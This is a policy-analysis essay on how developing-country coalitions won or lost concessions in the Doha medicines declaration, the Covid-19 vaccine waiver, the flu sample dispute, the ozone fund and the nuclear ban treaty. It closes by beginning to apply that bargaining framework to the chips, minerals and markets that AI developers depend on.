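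Rich countries may have found it easier to concede on medicines than on other subjects, because their drug companies had little revenue at stake. Developing countries had three-quarters of the world's people but made up less than 10% of the global drug market. The companies had more to fear if the declaration led voters in rich countries to ask why they paid thirty times the Indian price. That fear would help explain why rich countries' governments fought so hard over a declaration that cost them little directly.

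### Did the declaration only restate existing rights?

*Patents and pills, power and procedure* describes the coalition's aims more modestly. It argues that developing countries lacked the power to revise TRIPS, so they tried to clarify the rules, affirm rights they already had and make themselves less vulnerable to pressure from powerful states. In doing so they strengthened the patent system they had criticised. The coalition's own paper supports this reading, since it mainly argued that TRIPS already allowed compulsory licences and parallel imports. Even the extension to 2016 relied on Article 66, which let the least-developed countries ask for more time.

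But the American delegation acted as though something was at stake. In June it denied that Article 6 authorised parallel imports, but in November it accepted that members could set their own rules "without challenge". In July it opposed any affirmation by ministers, but it later agreed to a separate declaration. The version of the main clause closest to its position would have stated outright that the declaration changed no one's rights, but ministers left that sentence out. These positions were on record before the final bargaining, so they are fairly good evidence that the United States gave up something it wanted to keep, though it may have expected to trade some of them away.

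Restating a right can matter when the obstacle is doubt about the law. South Africa had a strong legal case in 1998 and still spent three years defending itself. The declaration made a similar suit harder to win, but it did not address the trade pressure that had come with the suit against South Africa. Ministers had dropped the coalition's proposed ban on sanctions and threats, so the United States could still withhold trade benefits from a country whose patent law it disliked.

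## What did the 2001 declaration change in practice?

The declaration confirmed that a government could license a local firm to copy a patented drug, but most African countries had no firm that could do it. They could import copies only if a firm in another country could lawfully make them. If the drug was also patented in the exporting country, the factory there needed its own compulsory licence, and Article 31 of TRIPS required most of the output under such a licence to be for the home market. A Canadian factory that made ten million tablets for Canadians under licence could have exported almost ten million more, but it could not have made the drug mainly for Uganda.

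India offered a way around this, but only until 2005, when it had to start granting drug patents and its firms would need permission to copy newer drugs. Paragraph 6 of the declaration required the TRIPS Council to find a solution by the end of 2002.

### The talks of 2002 and 2003

Developing countries and campaigners wanted to rely on Article 30, which allows limited exceptions to patent rights. A country could then have written a general exception for exports into its law, without requiring a licence for each order. The United States preferred to waive the home-market rule in Article 31, which would still require a licence, a notice and a payment for every shipment. Koivusalo and Mackintosh (2009), in *Global public action in health and pharmaceutical policies*, trace the Article 30 proposal to the campaigners' 1999 meeting in Amsterdam. Negotiators dropped the proposal after Doha.

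Delegates fought longest over which diseases the new rule under paragraph 6 of the declaration would cover. In November 2002 the heads of twenty American drug companies urged Robert Zoellick, the US trade representative, to limit it to serious epidemics, excluding cancer, heart disease and diabetes. The WTO's *Annual Report (2003) of the Council for TRIPS* (2003) notes that the Council resumed work on the paragraph on 20 December. Only the United States rejected the chairman's draft, which did not limit the diseases. It then promised not to bring disputes over drugs for HIV/AIDS, malaria, tuberculosis and similar epidemics. The WTO draft of October 2001 had offered African states a similar truce. In January Zoellick suggested in Pretoria that Brazil and India might not have Africa's best interests at heart.

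African governments did not break away. In August 2003 delegates from Brazil, India, Kenya, South Africa and the United States agreed on a statement for the chairman to read out, which said that members should use the system in good faith to protect health, not to pursue industrial or commercial aims. The United States then accepted the December draft unchanged, giving up the limit on diseases it had insisted on since the autumn.

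The WTO's *Implementation of Paragraph 6 of the Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement* (2003), adopted on 30 August, sets out the procedure:

1. The importing government tells the TRIPS Council which drug it needs and how much. Unless it is a least-developed country, it must also confirm that it cannot make enough of the drug itself.
2. If the drug has a patent in the importing country, that government issues a compulsory licence too. Least-developed countries may decline to enforce the patent instead.
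3. The exporting government licenses a manufacturer to make only the quantity requested, and all of it must go to the importing country.
4. The manufacturer labels the product as made under the system, gives it distinctive packaging, colour or shape where feasible, and posts the quantities on a website before shipping.
5. The exporting country sees that the patent holder gets a payment based on the drug's economic value to the importer. The importing country does not have to pay again.

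The importing country must also take reasonable steps to prevent re-export. Twenty-three rich countries, including the United States, Canada and most of Western Europe, declared they would never import under the system. One concession helped Africa in particular. If at least half the members of a regional trade group are least-developed countries, a developing member can export drugs it makes or imports under a compulsory licence to other members with the same health problem.

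MSF and Kenyan campaigners called the system unworkable. Harvey Bale, who ran the drug companies' international federation, replied that it involved no red tape because no country needed the WTO's approval. He was right about approval, but every order needed separate paperwork in at least two countries, and a manufacturer could not make extra tablets for later customers.

In December 2005, before anyone had used the system, members approved an amendment to make it permanent. According to the WTO, the amendment took effect in January 2017, once two-thirds of the members had accepted it. The others still rely on the 2003 waiver. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) gives the example of Côte d'Ivoire, which was covered by the amended TRIPS agreement while neighbouring Ghana was covered by the old one.

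### One order, for Rwanda

The only drugs ever shipped under the system went from Canada to Rwanda. Apotex, a Canadian generic drug maker, had combined three HIV medicines in one tablet called Apo-TriAvir. Most of the dates below come from Canada's 2010 statement to the TRIPS Council, which the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) published.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2005 | Apotex submits the tablet to Health Canada, the drug regulator |
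| June 2006 | Health Canada finishes its review, but no country has yet asked for the tablet |
| July 2007 | Apotex asks three patent holders for voluntary licences, and Rwanda notifies the WTO that it wants 15.6 million tablets |
| September 2007 | Apotex applies for a compulsory licence and gets it 15 days later |
| October 2007 | Rwanda opens a public tender for the drug |
| May 2008 | Apotex announces that it has won the tender |
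| September 2008 | Apotex ships 6,785,000 tablets |
| September 2009 | Apotex ships another 7,628,000 |

The Canadian HIV/AIDS Legal Network calculated that 15.6 million tablets, at two a day, would treat more than 21,000 patients for a year. Apotex shipped about 14.4 million, enough for roughly 19,700. The first shipment came fourteen months after Rwanda's notice, and the second came almost four years after Apotex approached the regulator.

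Canada told the Council that its own procedures had taken just over two months, counting from Apotex's letters to the patent holders until the licence. That leaves out the regulator's review, which Canadian law required for exports, and the year Apotex spent without a customer. Still, Rwanda's tender and the manufacturing took longer than the licensing. IP-Watch's *Last Cheaper AIDS Medicines for Rwanda Under WTO* (2009) reports that Apotex blamed the long procedure and did not intend to use the system again. *Canadian-made Drugs for Rwanda* (Hestermeyer, 2007) notes that one tablet needed a licence covering nine patented inventions.

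Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, looked for every reported use of the export system up to 2024. They found requests in Canada to make a leukaemia drug in 2004, a flu drug in 2006 and a Covid-19 vaccine for Bolivia in 2021. All three failed because Canadian law allows such exports only for products on an official list, and none of these was on it. In early 2026 the South Centre, a Geneva research body funded by developing countries, still called for an inquiry into "the system's non-use" in its *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference*.

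### How governments got cheaper drugs without it

Weber and Mills (2010), in *A one-time-only combination*, argue that governments avoided the export system mainly because they feared retaliation. An importing country has to announce its plans in Geneva, where the patent holder's government will read them. They also counted fewer than a dozen countries that had issued compulsory licences for their own patients by the end of 2008, and took this as evidence of the same fear.

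Later counts suggest that governments overrode patents far more often, but quietly. ‘t Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues (2018), in *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities*, collected licences, notices and letters that procurement agencies had sent to suppliers. They found 176 cases, across 89 countries, in which governments used or considered a measure to get cheaper generics between 2001 and 2016. Governments carried out 152 of these measures. Most of the cases were part of routine buying, and 137 concerned HIV/AIDS or related diseases. In 26 cases the government assured the supplier that there was no relevant patent, although one did exist in 22 of them.

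Dunn and colleagues extended the count to 2024, including only patent measures. Of 149 compulsory licences that governments issued, announced or received requests for, 91 went ahead. Another 23 lapsed because the patent holder offered a discount, a donation or a voluntary licence. The database also records 46 uses of the rule that lets least-developed countries ignore drug patents, which WTO members have extended to 2033. ’t Hoen worked on both studies and had been MSF's coordinator for policy and advocacy, so she had an interest in showing that the declaration worked. However, the team rejected 23 of 39 newly reported cases because it could not verify them, which is somewhat reassuring.

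These measures worked because Indian firms were already making the drugs. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Trade Organization Members Embark on Review of the TRIPS Agreement* explains that the main legal obstacle was often a patent in the importing country, which could block a shipment from India. The importing government could remove that obstacle on its own by issuing a licence or promising not to enforce the patent. By 2008 generics made up 95% by volume of the HIV drugs that international donors paid for, and most came from India. Rwanda, a least-developed country, could have bought from India without involving Canada.

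It is harder to say how much of this the declaration caused. In 2001 companies held patents on 13 of 15 HIV drugs in South Africa, but on few or none of them in most other African countries, and many patients could not have afforded even the generic price. After 2003 the Global Fund and the American PEPFAR programme began paying for treatment on a large scale. ’t Hoen and colleagues attribute most of the rise in the use of flexibilities to this money. They credit the declaration with the narrower effect of giving governments a legal basis for the written assurances wanted by suppliers who feared lawsuits. The Global Fund also told recipients to use the flexibilities to get the lowest price.

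Only a few studies have tried to measure how compulsory licences affect prices. *The Effects of Compulsory Licensing* (Martin‐Bassols, Serra‐Burriel and Vokinger, 2026) compared 39 HIV drug licences in 11 countries with the same market in 61 countries that issued none. Prices fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely prices usually vary), and sales rose by about as much. Thailand issued 20 of the 39 licences, and when it was excluded, the rise in sales was half as large and could have been due to chance. The data also omit government tenders and donor programmes, through which most African patients got their drugs, so the study provides little evidence about the countries that had asked for the declaration.

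Voluntary licences have since taken over much of this work. The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010, negotiates with companies for the right to let generic firms make their drugs, and by the end of 2017 its HIV licences covered at least 87% of adults with HIV in developing countries. Companies often agreed to such terms after a government had threatened a compulsory licence. They have been less willing to license drugs for cancer and other chronic diseases. Dunn and colleagues find that governments went ahead with about 70% of the compulsory licences proposed up to 2016, but only a third of those proposed since.

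In the cases that drew attention, governments that acted openly faced retaliation or threats. After Thailand licensed two HIV drugs, the American company Abbott Laboratories refused to launch several new medicines there, and the United States put Thailand on a watch list of countries with weak patent protection. When Colombia considered a licence for the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2016, American officials threatened to withdraw money from its peace process. The coalition had proposed a ban on such threats, but ministers at Doha dropped it from the declaration.

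### Stricter patent terms in trade agreements

Rich states also used separate trade deals to seek the patent protection they could not get at the WTO. Lawyers call the stricter terms in these deals TRIPS-plus. Some lengthen patents to make up for slow approvals. Others bar drug regulators from approving a generic while a patent is in force, or give companies exclusive rights over their clinical trial data.

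Data exclusivity can prevent a firm from using a compulsory licence. A generic firm normally shows that its tablet behaves like the original and relies on the trials that the original company ran. If the regulator cannot use those trials for five years, a firm with a valid licence must repeat them to sell the drug during that time. The coalition had asked ministers to settle this in 2001, but the declaration did not address it.

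*What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* (Tenni, Moir and colleagues, 2022) reviews 91 studies. The best evidence about a poorer country's trade agreement comes from Jordan, which signed a deal with the United States in 2000, the year before the Doha declaration. One study found that data exclusivity prevented generic competition for 79% of the medicines that 21 multinational companies launched there between 2001 and 2006, at an extra cost of $6 million to $22 million. Another estimated that delays to generics cost private buyers about $18 million in 2004.

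Most of the other figures are forecasts. One model predicted that the ten-year patent extension the US demanded from Thailand would raise medicine prices there by 32%, but the talks broke down in 2006. Two campaign groups calculated that the EU's proposals to Peru would add $459 million to Peru's drug bill by 2025. Both forecasts are based on opening demands, which are usually tougher than the final terms. Tenni and colleagues also found few studies of the poorest countries.

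These trade deals gave the producers the advantage that the Africa Group's unity had denied them in Geneva. A country such as Jordan or Peru negotiated alone and wanted access to a much larger market. The declaration still protected these countries from a WTO case over a compulsory licence, but it did not release them from commitments they had made in other treaties.

The WTO's own protection may also be weakening. Members have long agreed not to bring "non-violation" complaints under TRIPS, in which a state claims that a lawful measure has deprived it of benefits it expected. Without this moratorium, a government could face such a complaint even if it used a TRIPS flexibility correctly. Ministers had regularly renewed the moratorium since 2001, but South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) calls their 2026 conference in Yaoundé a "missed opportunity".

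### The Covid-19 waiver

On 2 October 2020, two months before the first large vaccination campaigns, India and South Africa proposed that WTO members suspend much of TRIPS during the pandemic. The waiver would have covered patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets on anything needed to prevent, contain or treat Covid-19. The Africa Group and the least-developed countries later joined, bringing the number of sponsors to more than sixty members.

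The EU, Britain, Switzerland and Japan opposed the waiver. The United States also opposed it at first, as did Brazil, which had been a leading member of the 2001 coalition. The EU argued that shortages came from a lack of factories and raw materials, and that governments could already issue compulsory licences. In May 2021 the Biden administration announced that it would support a waiver for vaccines only. The EU replied with a proposal to clarify the existing rules on licences.

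Ministers adopted a much narrower decision on 17 June 2022. For five years, developing countries may authorise firms to make Covid-19 vaccines without the patent holder's consent and export any share of the output to one another. The decision does not cover trade secrets, treatments or tests. Its main change was to lift the home-market rule again, with simpler procedures than the 2003 system.

By then vaccines were no longer scarce. In the spring of 2022 the South African company Aspen, which was licensed to sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine across Africa, reported that it had no orders. A government that uses the decision must notify the TRIPS Council, and South Centre's *TRIPS Matrix* (2024) lists no such notice among the notifications for the Council's November 2024 meeting.

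Ministers had given themselves six months to decide whether to cover treatments and tests as well. They missed the deadline, and the United States asked its trade commission for a study, which took until October 2023. Early in 2024 members reported that they could not agree. Pandemic preparedness was still on the Council's agenda in November 2026, according to WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026).

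### Why the health argument achieved less

Campaigners again asked why companies' patents should come before patients' lives. The argument helped persuade the American government in May 2021, against the wishes of its own drug companies. But it was weaker than in 2001, when Indian firms were already making cheap copies and patents clearly kept existing drugs from patients. A Covid-19 vaccine was much harder to copy, because a firm needed the maker's methods, cells or specialised ingredients as well as the patent. *Compulsory licensing of pharmaceuticals during public health crisis* (Li and Guo, 2025) makes a similar point about how hard it is to replicate production.

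Moderna's vaccine provides a partial test of whether patents were the main obstacle. In October 2020 the company promised not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, but no copy reached patients as a result. Afrigen, a company in Cape Town working with the World Health Organization, made a laboratory batch in early 2022 without Moderna's help. This supports the opponents' claim that patents were not the main obstacle, but also the sponsors' request to include trade secrets, which the final decision left out.

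The 2001 declaration let opponents of the coalition's 2020 request argue credibly that the WTO had already settled the conflict between patents and health, and they could point to the right to issue compulsory licences. The 2020 request was much larger than the one in 2001, because it asked members to suspend TRIPS rather than confirm what it allowed.

The drug companies were also in a stronger position by 2021. In 2001 they were suing South Africa over medicines for AIDS, which rich countries had largely learned to treat, and Africa accounted for about 1% of their sales. In 2021 voters in rich countries were queuing for their vaccines, and Pfizer alone sold about $37 billion of its vaccine. Governments that had bought the first doses did not want to quarrel with the suppliers.

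Koivusalo and Mackintosh argued in 2009 that campaigners were better at setting the agenda on medicines than at shaping the solutions. The waiver fits that description. Its sponsors kept the subject before the WTO for three years and changed the American position, but its opponents could wait, because members could not change TRIPS without consensus and fewer people were short of vaccines with each month of delay.

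## Which conditions decided the outcomes, and do they hold in other cases?

The G77 won its seabed terms in 1982 and lost most of them in 1994. Many of the states that won the medicines declaration in 2001 asked the same organisation for a pandemic waiver in 2020 and got little. In both cases the subject and most of the coalition's members stayed the same, so what changed between the two dates is a fair guide to what produced the earlier gains.

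The table scores the four negotiations on the five conditions. "Yes" means the condition held when producers had to decide, and "partly" means it held only for some members, some issues or some of the time.

| Condition | Seabed, 1982 | Seabed, 1994 | Medicines, 2001 | Covid-19 waiver, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers have a poor outside option | Partly. Companies needed secure title and navies wanted passage, but some states had begun licensing on their own | No. Nobody was about to mine, and ships used the straits anyway | Yes. Rich states wanted a trade round and had failed to launch one in 1999 | No. Without a deal the existing patent rules stayed in force |
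| The coalition holds something hard to replace | Yes. Its consent to a package covering title and passage | Partly. Only the Convention offered title that most states would recognise, but no company needed it yet | Partly. Its consent to the trade round | No |
| The coalition stays together | Yes | Partly. It accepted the result as a group, but India sided with other investors on some points | Yes. It turned down a separate truce for sub-Saharan Africa | Partly. The sponsors held together, but Brazil opposed them at first |
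| Refusal is costly to producers' reputations | Partly. It mattered to Kissinger and much less to Reagan | No | Yes | Partly. The American position moved and the European one barely did |
| The coalition can use its gains without the producers' further help | No | Partly. It can block Council decisions alone, but needs foreign firms to work its reserved sites | Yes, where governments could buy from India | No. Copying a vaccine took the maker's know-how |
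| Result | Strong terms, which most mining states refused to join | Most of those terms removed | Most of the legal clarifications it sought, and well over a hundred later uses | A narrow decision that governments do not seem to have used |

The timing of the concessions supports the first condition better than a single score for the whole negotiation can. The industrial states made their largest concessions in 1976, before any of them had passed a licensing law. By 1982 four had done so, and the United States refused to concede more. Some of these scores are still debatable. For example, one could score the producers' outside option in 1982 as plainly poor, because a few American mining companies were still worried about losing the treaty.

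The coalition's leverage over the 2001 trade round is also debatable. Its members could block the launch, but this was not enough to get their wider proposals for reforming TRIPS adopted.

The five conditions in the table also omit the coalition's own outside option, though in Nash's example a coalition gains as much by improving its own as by worsening the producers'. In 2001 African governments could already buy cheap HIV drugs from India, so they could have treated some patients even without a declaration. The G77 had no such fallback in 1982, because its members could not have mined the seabed themselves.

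### Rights and promises

The widest gap in the table is between the 1982 and 2001 scores on the last condition. In 1982 the G77 won promises of loans for the Enterprise, guarantees of its debts, and the sale of mining technology. Each promise depended on a parliament or company in a producer state, and when those states stayed out, the Enterprise had no money and no equipment. In 2001 the Africa Group won confirmation of a right that a health ministry could use by issuing a licence or writing to a supplier.

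The medicines declaration allows a closer comparison because it gave the same coalition both kinds of gain on the same day. It confirmed the right to license a patent at home and promised an export system that needed a second government's licence. Governments have used the right at home in dozens of cases and the export system once. Part of this gap arose because countries that could buy from India had little need to import from anywhere else.

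Governments did not use the right entirely alone. Donors, mostly in rich countries, paid for much of the treatment, and Thailand suffered retaliation for its licences. A right of this kind also covers only what a government can do on its own territory, but it could still affect producers indirectly, as when a company offered a discount to head off a licence.

### Indonesia's bird flu samples

Two negotiations and their sequels prove little by themselves, so it helps to test the conditions on other cases. Late in 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO). For about fifty years WHO's laboratories had collected flu viruses from around the world, and vaccine makers had used them for free. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler 2008) recounts that the Indonesian government had learned that an Australian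 company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified samples without asking the countries that supplied them. Indonesia expected to get little of any vaccine that resulted.

Indonesia had the most human cases of any country, so WHO could not track the virus properly without it. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million to build up vaccine production, but Indonesia held out. In May the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, asked for new rules on sharing both viruses and the benefits from them. Other developing countries sponsored Indonesia's resolution and pressed for binding terms, according to *Stretching health diplomacy beyond ‘Global’ problem solving*.

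Indonesia drew on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty meant to help countries conserve their plants and animals, to claim sovereignty over the viruses. The argument had a weakness, as Fidler points out, because nobody wants to conserve bird flu. But he concludes that the legal argument may have mattered less than Indonesia's possession of the samples, which others had to bargain for.

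Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO members adopted in May 2011, vaccine makers that receive the viruses sign a supply agreement and choose at least two commitments from a list. One option in WHO's *SMTA 2*, the standard agreement, is to donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine to WHO as they produce it. Manufacturers that use the laboratory network also pay an annual contribution. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, these payments have raised $350 million and supported 86 countries, and the agreements have secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production.

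Eleven per cent is a modest share for the countries that have most of the world's people. The promise is also untested, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. In the next one, governments with vaccine factories may restrict exports, as India and the EU did with Covid vaccines in 2021. The annual payments are better evidence of influence on companies' conduct. Companies have made them for years, probably because they regularly need new virus samples.

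### The same bargain in the Pandemic Agreement

The 2011 framework covers only influenza. In May 2025 WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement but put off the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) that would extend the flu bargain to other diseases. The agreement cannot operate without the annex. Members missed their first deadline for finishing it, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year.

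*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) sets out the two main proposals. The Africa Group wants supplying countries to keep control of samples and raw data, and users to accept binding terms early. The EU would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with lighter conditions for some users. Both proposals include binding contracts, but the EU and other industrial states warn that imposing them on all researchers from the start would slow research and push companies to work around the system.

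The developing countries have stayed fairly united. In December 2025, more than 80 states submitted draft contracts. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that when talks resumed in September 2026, nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening asked for contracts. The ninth round ended on 13 November without an agreement, though the chairs praised the progress. *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (News.at, 2026) lists further rounds for January, February and March, ahead of the new May 2027 deadline.

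The pathogen samples these states hold, however, are easier to replace than Indonesia's were. Scientists can now post a virus's genetic sequence online within days of finding it, and a company can design a vaccine from the sequence, as Moderna did in January 2020. James Love, a campaigner in the TRIPS debates of the 1990s, shares the coalition's aims but doubts its method. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that withholding pathogens gives no reliable leverage because companies can find them elsewhere. He would attach the obligations to the approval and sale of the finished products, where governments do have power over manufacturers. That would suit India or Brazil better than Barbados, whose market a manufacturer could ignore unless many small states acted together.

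Pakistan, speaking for its region at the November talks, rejected the claim that companies can get sequences anyway. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Pakistan distinguished a sequence that happens to be available somewhere from one that a company can get quickly, lawfully and traceably. Companies value legal certainty, as the seabed consortia did. But the United States, which has left WHO, drafted health-aid agreements in late 2025 that asked individual African governments to share specimens with it directly. If enough governments sign such agreements, American companies will have a lawful route of their own.

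The outcome of the annex is not yet known. If members adopt strong contracts in 2027 that rest only on access to pathogens, that will be evidence against the condition that a coalition must hold something hard to replace.

### The ozone fund of 1990

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required states to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs then used in refrigerators and aerosols. Companies in a few rich countries made most CFCs and were developing the substitutes. The Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply but no dedicated fund, and China and India stayed out. They used few CFCs at the time, but they had more than a third of the world's people, many of whom would soon want refrigerators, so their growing use could eventually have undone the cuts made elsewhere.

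In May 1990 the American government opposed a new fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It dropped its opposition in June, shortly before the parties met in London and agreed to create the fund. The fund would start with $160 million over three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and developing countries got seven seats each on the fund's executive committee, and decisions that went to a vote needed a majority in each group. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion, and in 2023 the parties agreed on a budget of $965 million for the next three years.

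This looks like a serious problem for the fifth condition, because producers have kept a promise of money for more than thirty years. The terms of the deal suggest why they kept it. Under the 1990 amendment, developing countries' ability to carry out their own cuts depends on receiving the money and technology. If rich states had stopped paying, they would have put at risk a phase-out they still wanted. The G77 had no such leverage over the industrial states in 1994, because nobody then needed the seabed.

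The fifth condition therefore needs amending. A coalition's gains last if it can use them alone or keep withholding something that producers still want. The flu payments also fit the amended condition.

The ozone case was unusually favourable to developing countries. China and India could make CFCs themselves, so they could tolerate staying out of the agreement, which most coalitions cannot. The fund was also cheap for rich countries, whose chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes.

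### The nuclear ban of 2017

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the opposite case, in which a coalition wrote the text without the nuclear-armed states. States without nuclear weapons were frustrated with the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any member can block a decision, so they used their majority in the UN General Assembly to call a separate conference. It adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the vote against.

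The nuclear weapons ban treaty came into force in 2021. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that 101 countries have joined or are in the process of joining. None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them, and neither are the other NATO members, Japan, South Korea or Australia, which rely on American protection. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

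The parties ended their first review conference in New York on 4 December 2026. They adopted a declaration that called nuclear deterrence a fallacy, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), from Japan's Jiji Press. They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) notes that they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

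The coalition was united and had a strong moral case, but the nuclear-armed states lost nothing they needed by staying away. Supporters expect the ban to work slowly, by making the weapons shameful, and nine years may be too short to judge whether it will. So far the nuclear-armed states have shown little sign of this and are modernising their arsenals.

### One institution or many

A rival explanation puts more weight on how many organisations make the rules than on what each side holds. In *African Coalitions and Global Economic Governance*, Nelson (2016) compares African states' efforts on food safety, patents and farm trade. He finds that coalitions struggle as more institutions gain authority over a subject, and coordinate more easily when one institution clearly leads. In his chapter on patents, *Global IP Governance and African Coalitions*, he argues that African states succeeded on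 medicines because a single institution temporarily dominated rule-making. He attributes their later difficulties to authority spreading across the WTO, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and bodies dealing with biodiversity and food, which also let rich states choose the forum that suited them.

A diplomatic mission with one official for patents can follow one organisation closely, but not five. The political scientist Florian Rabitz describes a related pattern, in which developing countries take their claims to UN forums that regard the claims as legitimate but cannot turn them into effective results.

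The record on traditional knowledge and genetic resources also partly fits. An analysis published by Infojustice blamed fragmented authority for helping some countries manipulate forums in the WIPO talks, but it also blamed the technical complexity of the subject. WIPO members adopted a treaty in May 2024, after more than twenty years of talks. It requires patent applicants to disclose where genetic resources came from, which is much less than many developing countries had wanted.

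Fragmentation explains the stricter patent terms that Jordan and others accepted in separate trade deals. It does not explain the outcome of the Covid-19 waiver request, because the coalition took that request to the same organisation that had adopted the 2001 declaration, under the same consensus rule. It also does not explain why the G77 lost its seabed terms, since that happened in a single set of UN talks. Having more than one forum or body of law sometimes helps the weaker side. Indonesia used biodiversity law to strengthen its position at WHO, and the states that wanted a nuclear ban avoided a veto by moving to another forum.

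The two explanations overlap because another forum is one kind of outside option for producers. Nelson's argument is most useful for explaining how producers get such an option and why coalitions struggle to stay together. It is less convincing as an alternative to the five conditions.

### How strong the conditions look

The best-supported condition is the strength of the producers' outside option. Every substantial gain came when producers wanted something they could not easily get without the coalition, and the G77's terms shrank as that need faded. The coalition's hold on something hard to replace also has good support, especially in the flu and nuclear cases. But the two conditions rose and fell almost together in all seven cases, so it is nearly impossible to tell whether the second adds anything to the first.

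Unity matters less than the medicines talks suggest. The nuclear ban's supporters were united but changed little. Indonesia began alone, and China and India had most of the leverage in the ozone talks. A coalition seems to need unity most when no member has much to offer by itself, as in the Africa Group, because producers can then replace any member that holds out.

The evidence is weakest for reputation. It helped in 2001 and perhaps in 1990, when the Americans gave way after public criticism, but in both cases producers gave up little. The nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons, which they value highly, despite decades of criticism. Reputation may therefore affect only how generous producers are when they have little to lose.

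Seven cases cannot settle much more than this. If each condition either held or failed, there would be 32 possible combinations, and seven cases could cover at most seven of them. The cases are also not a random sample, because historians write about coalitions that won something or failed publicly, and seldom about demands that governments dropped before anyone formally proposed them. Jones's ten trade negotiations are a partial check, because she included the dull failures, and they also suggest that what each side stood to lose mattered. But anyone scoring a past negotiation already knows how it ended, so it is tempting to judge the producers' alternative poor whenever they gave way.

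## What do AI producers need from states without frontier compute?

AI developers rely on other countries for machines, minerals, electricity, customers and staff, and the American and Chinese governments want those countries' diplomatic support. They could replace some of these within months, but replacing others would take a decade or so.

The table lists the main needs. The cobalt shares come from the U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026), and the data-centre share comes from Epoch AI's customs data. The chip shares are common industry estimates, and the replacement times are rough judgements. The last column gives the smallest group of states that holds most of what producers would miss.

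| What producers need | Who holds it | Time to replace it | States that would have to act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | The Netherlands, 100% | Ten years or more | One |
| The most advanced chips | Taiwan, about 90% | Three to five years | One |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, about 80% | Two to four years | One |
| Cobalt | DR Congo, 73% of mining; Indonesia, 14% | Months | Two |
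| Copper | Chile, DR Congo and Peru, about half of mining | Many years, though AI companies can outbid other buyers | Three |
| Sites and power for data centres | All states except the producers, close to a fifth of AI compute acquired since 2022 | One to three years | Dozens |
| Rich markets | The EU, about a sixth of world output | No replacement, but developers can delay a release or stay away | One bloc |
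| Data, workers and users | All states except the producers, almost four-fifths of the world's people | Months for workers, longer for users | Dozens |
| Votes at the United Nations | All states except the producers, 191 of 193 | Developers can train and sell without them | About 97 for a majority |

### Machines, chips and memory

ASML, the Dutch maker of EUV machines, began work on the technology in the late 1990s, and chipmakers first used it in volume production around 2019. A rival would have to repeat much of that work and find suppliers as good as ASML's, which include the German company that makes its mirrors.

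ASML cannot meet current demand, which makes its machines even harder to replace. *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (Euronews, 2026) reports third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion and the company's warning that supply will fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028. Some customers want to place orders for 2030. ASML ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, more than its €32.7 billion in sales that year (ASML, 2026).

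The Dutch government could therefore hurt chipmakers badly by refusing export licences, but it has already used this leverage against China, one of the two producers. Under American pressure, it has refused to license EUV machines for China since 2019. It would have trouble using the same leverage against the United States, because ASML builds the machines' light source in San Diego and the US government could stop production by withholding that part.

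Taiwan and South Korea have a different problem, which is that they depend on the United States for their defence. Samsung and Intel could take over some of TSMC's work, but they would need years to match its volume, and the American company Micron makes most of the memory that South Korean firms do not. Even so, it is hard to imagine Taiwan cutting off American chip buyers over AI testing rules while it needs American help against China.

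### What Congo's cobalt ban showed

Developing countries have more to offer in minerals, and some of their leaders have linked minerals to AI in speeches. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, lists gallium, germanium, tantalum and tungsten among the minor materials that industries such as chipmaking and data centres need. Most gallium and germanium comes from China, which is itself an AI producer. Tantalum is a better prospect for a coalition because much of it comes from DR Congo and Rwanda, though chips and circuit boards use only small amounts.

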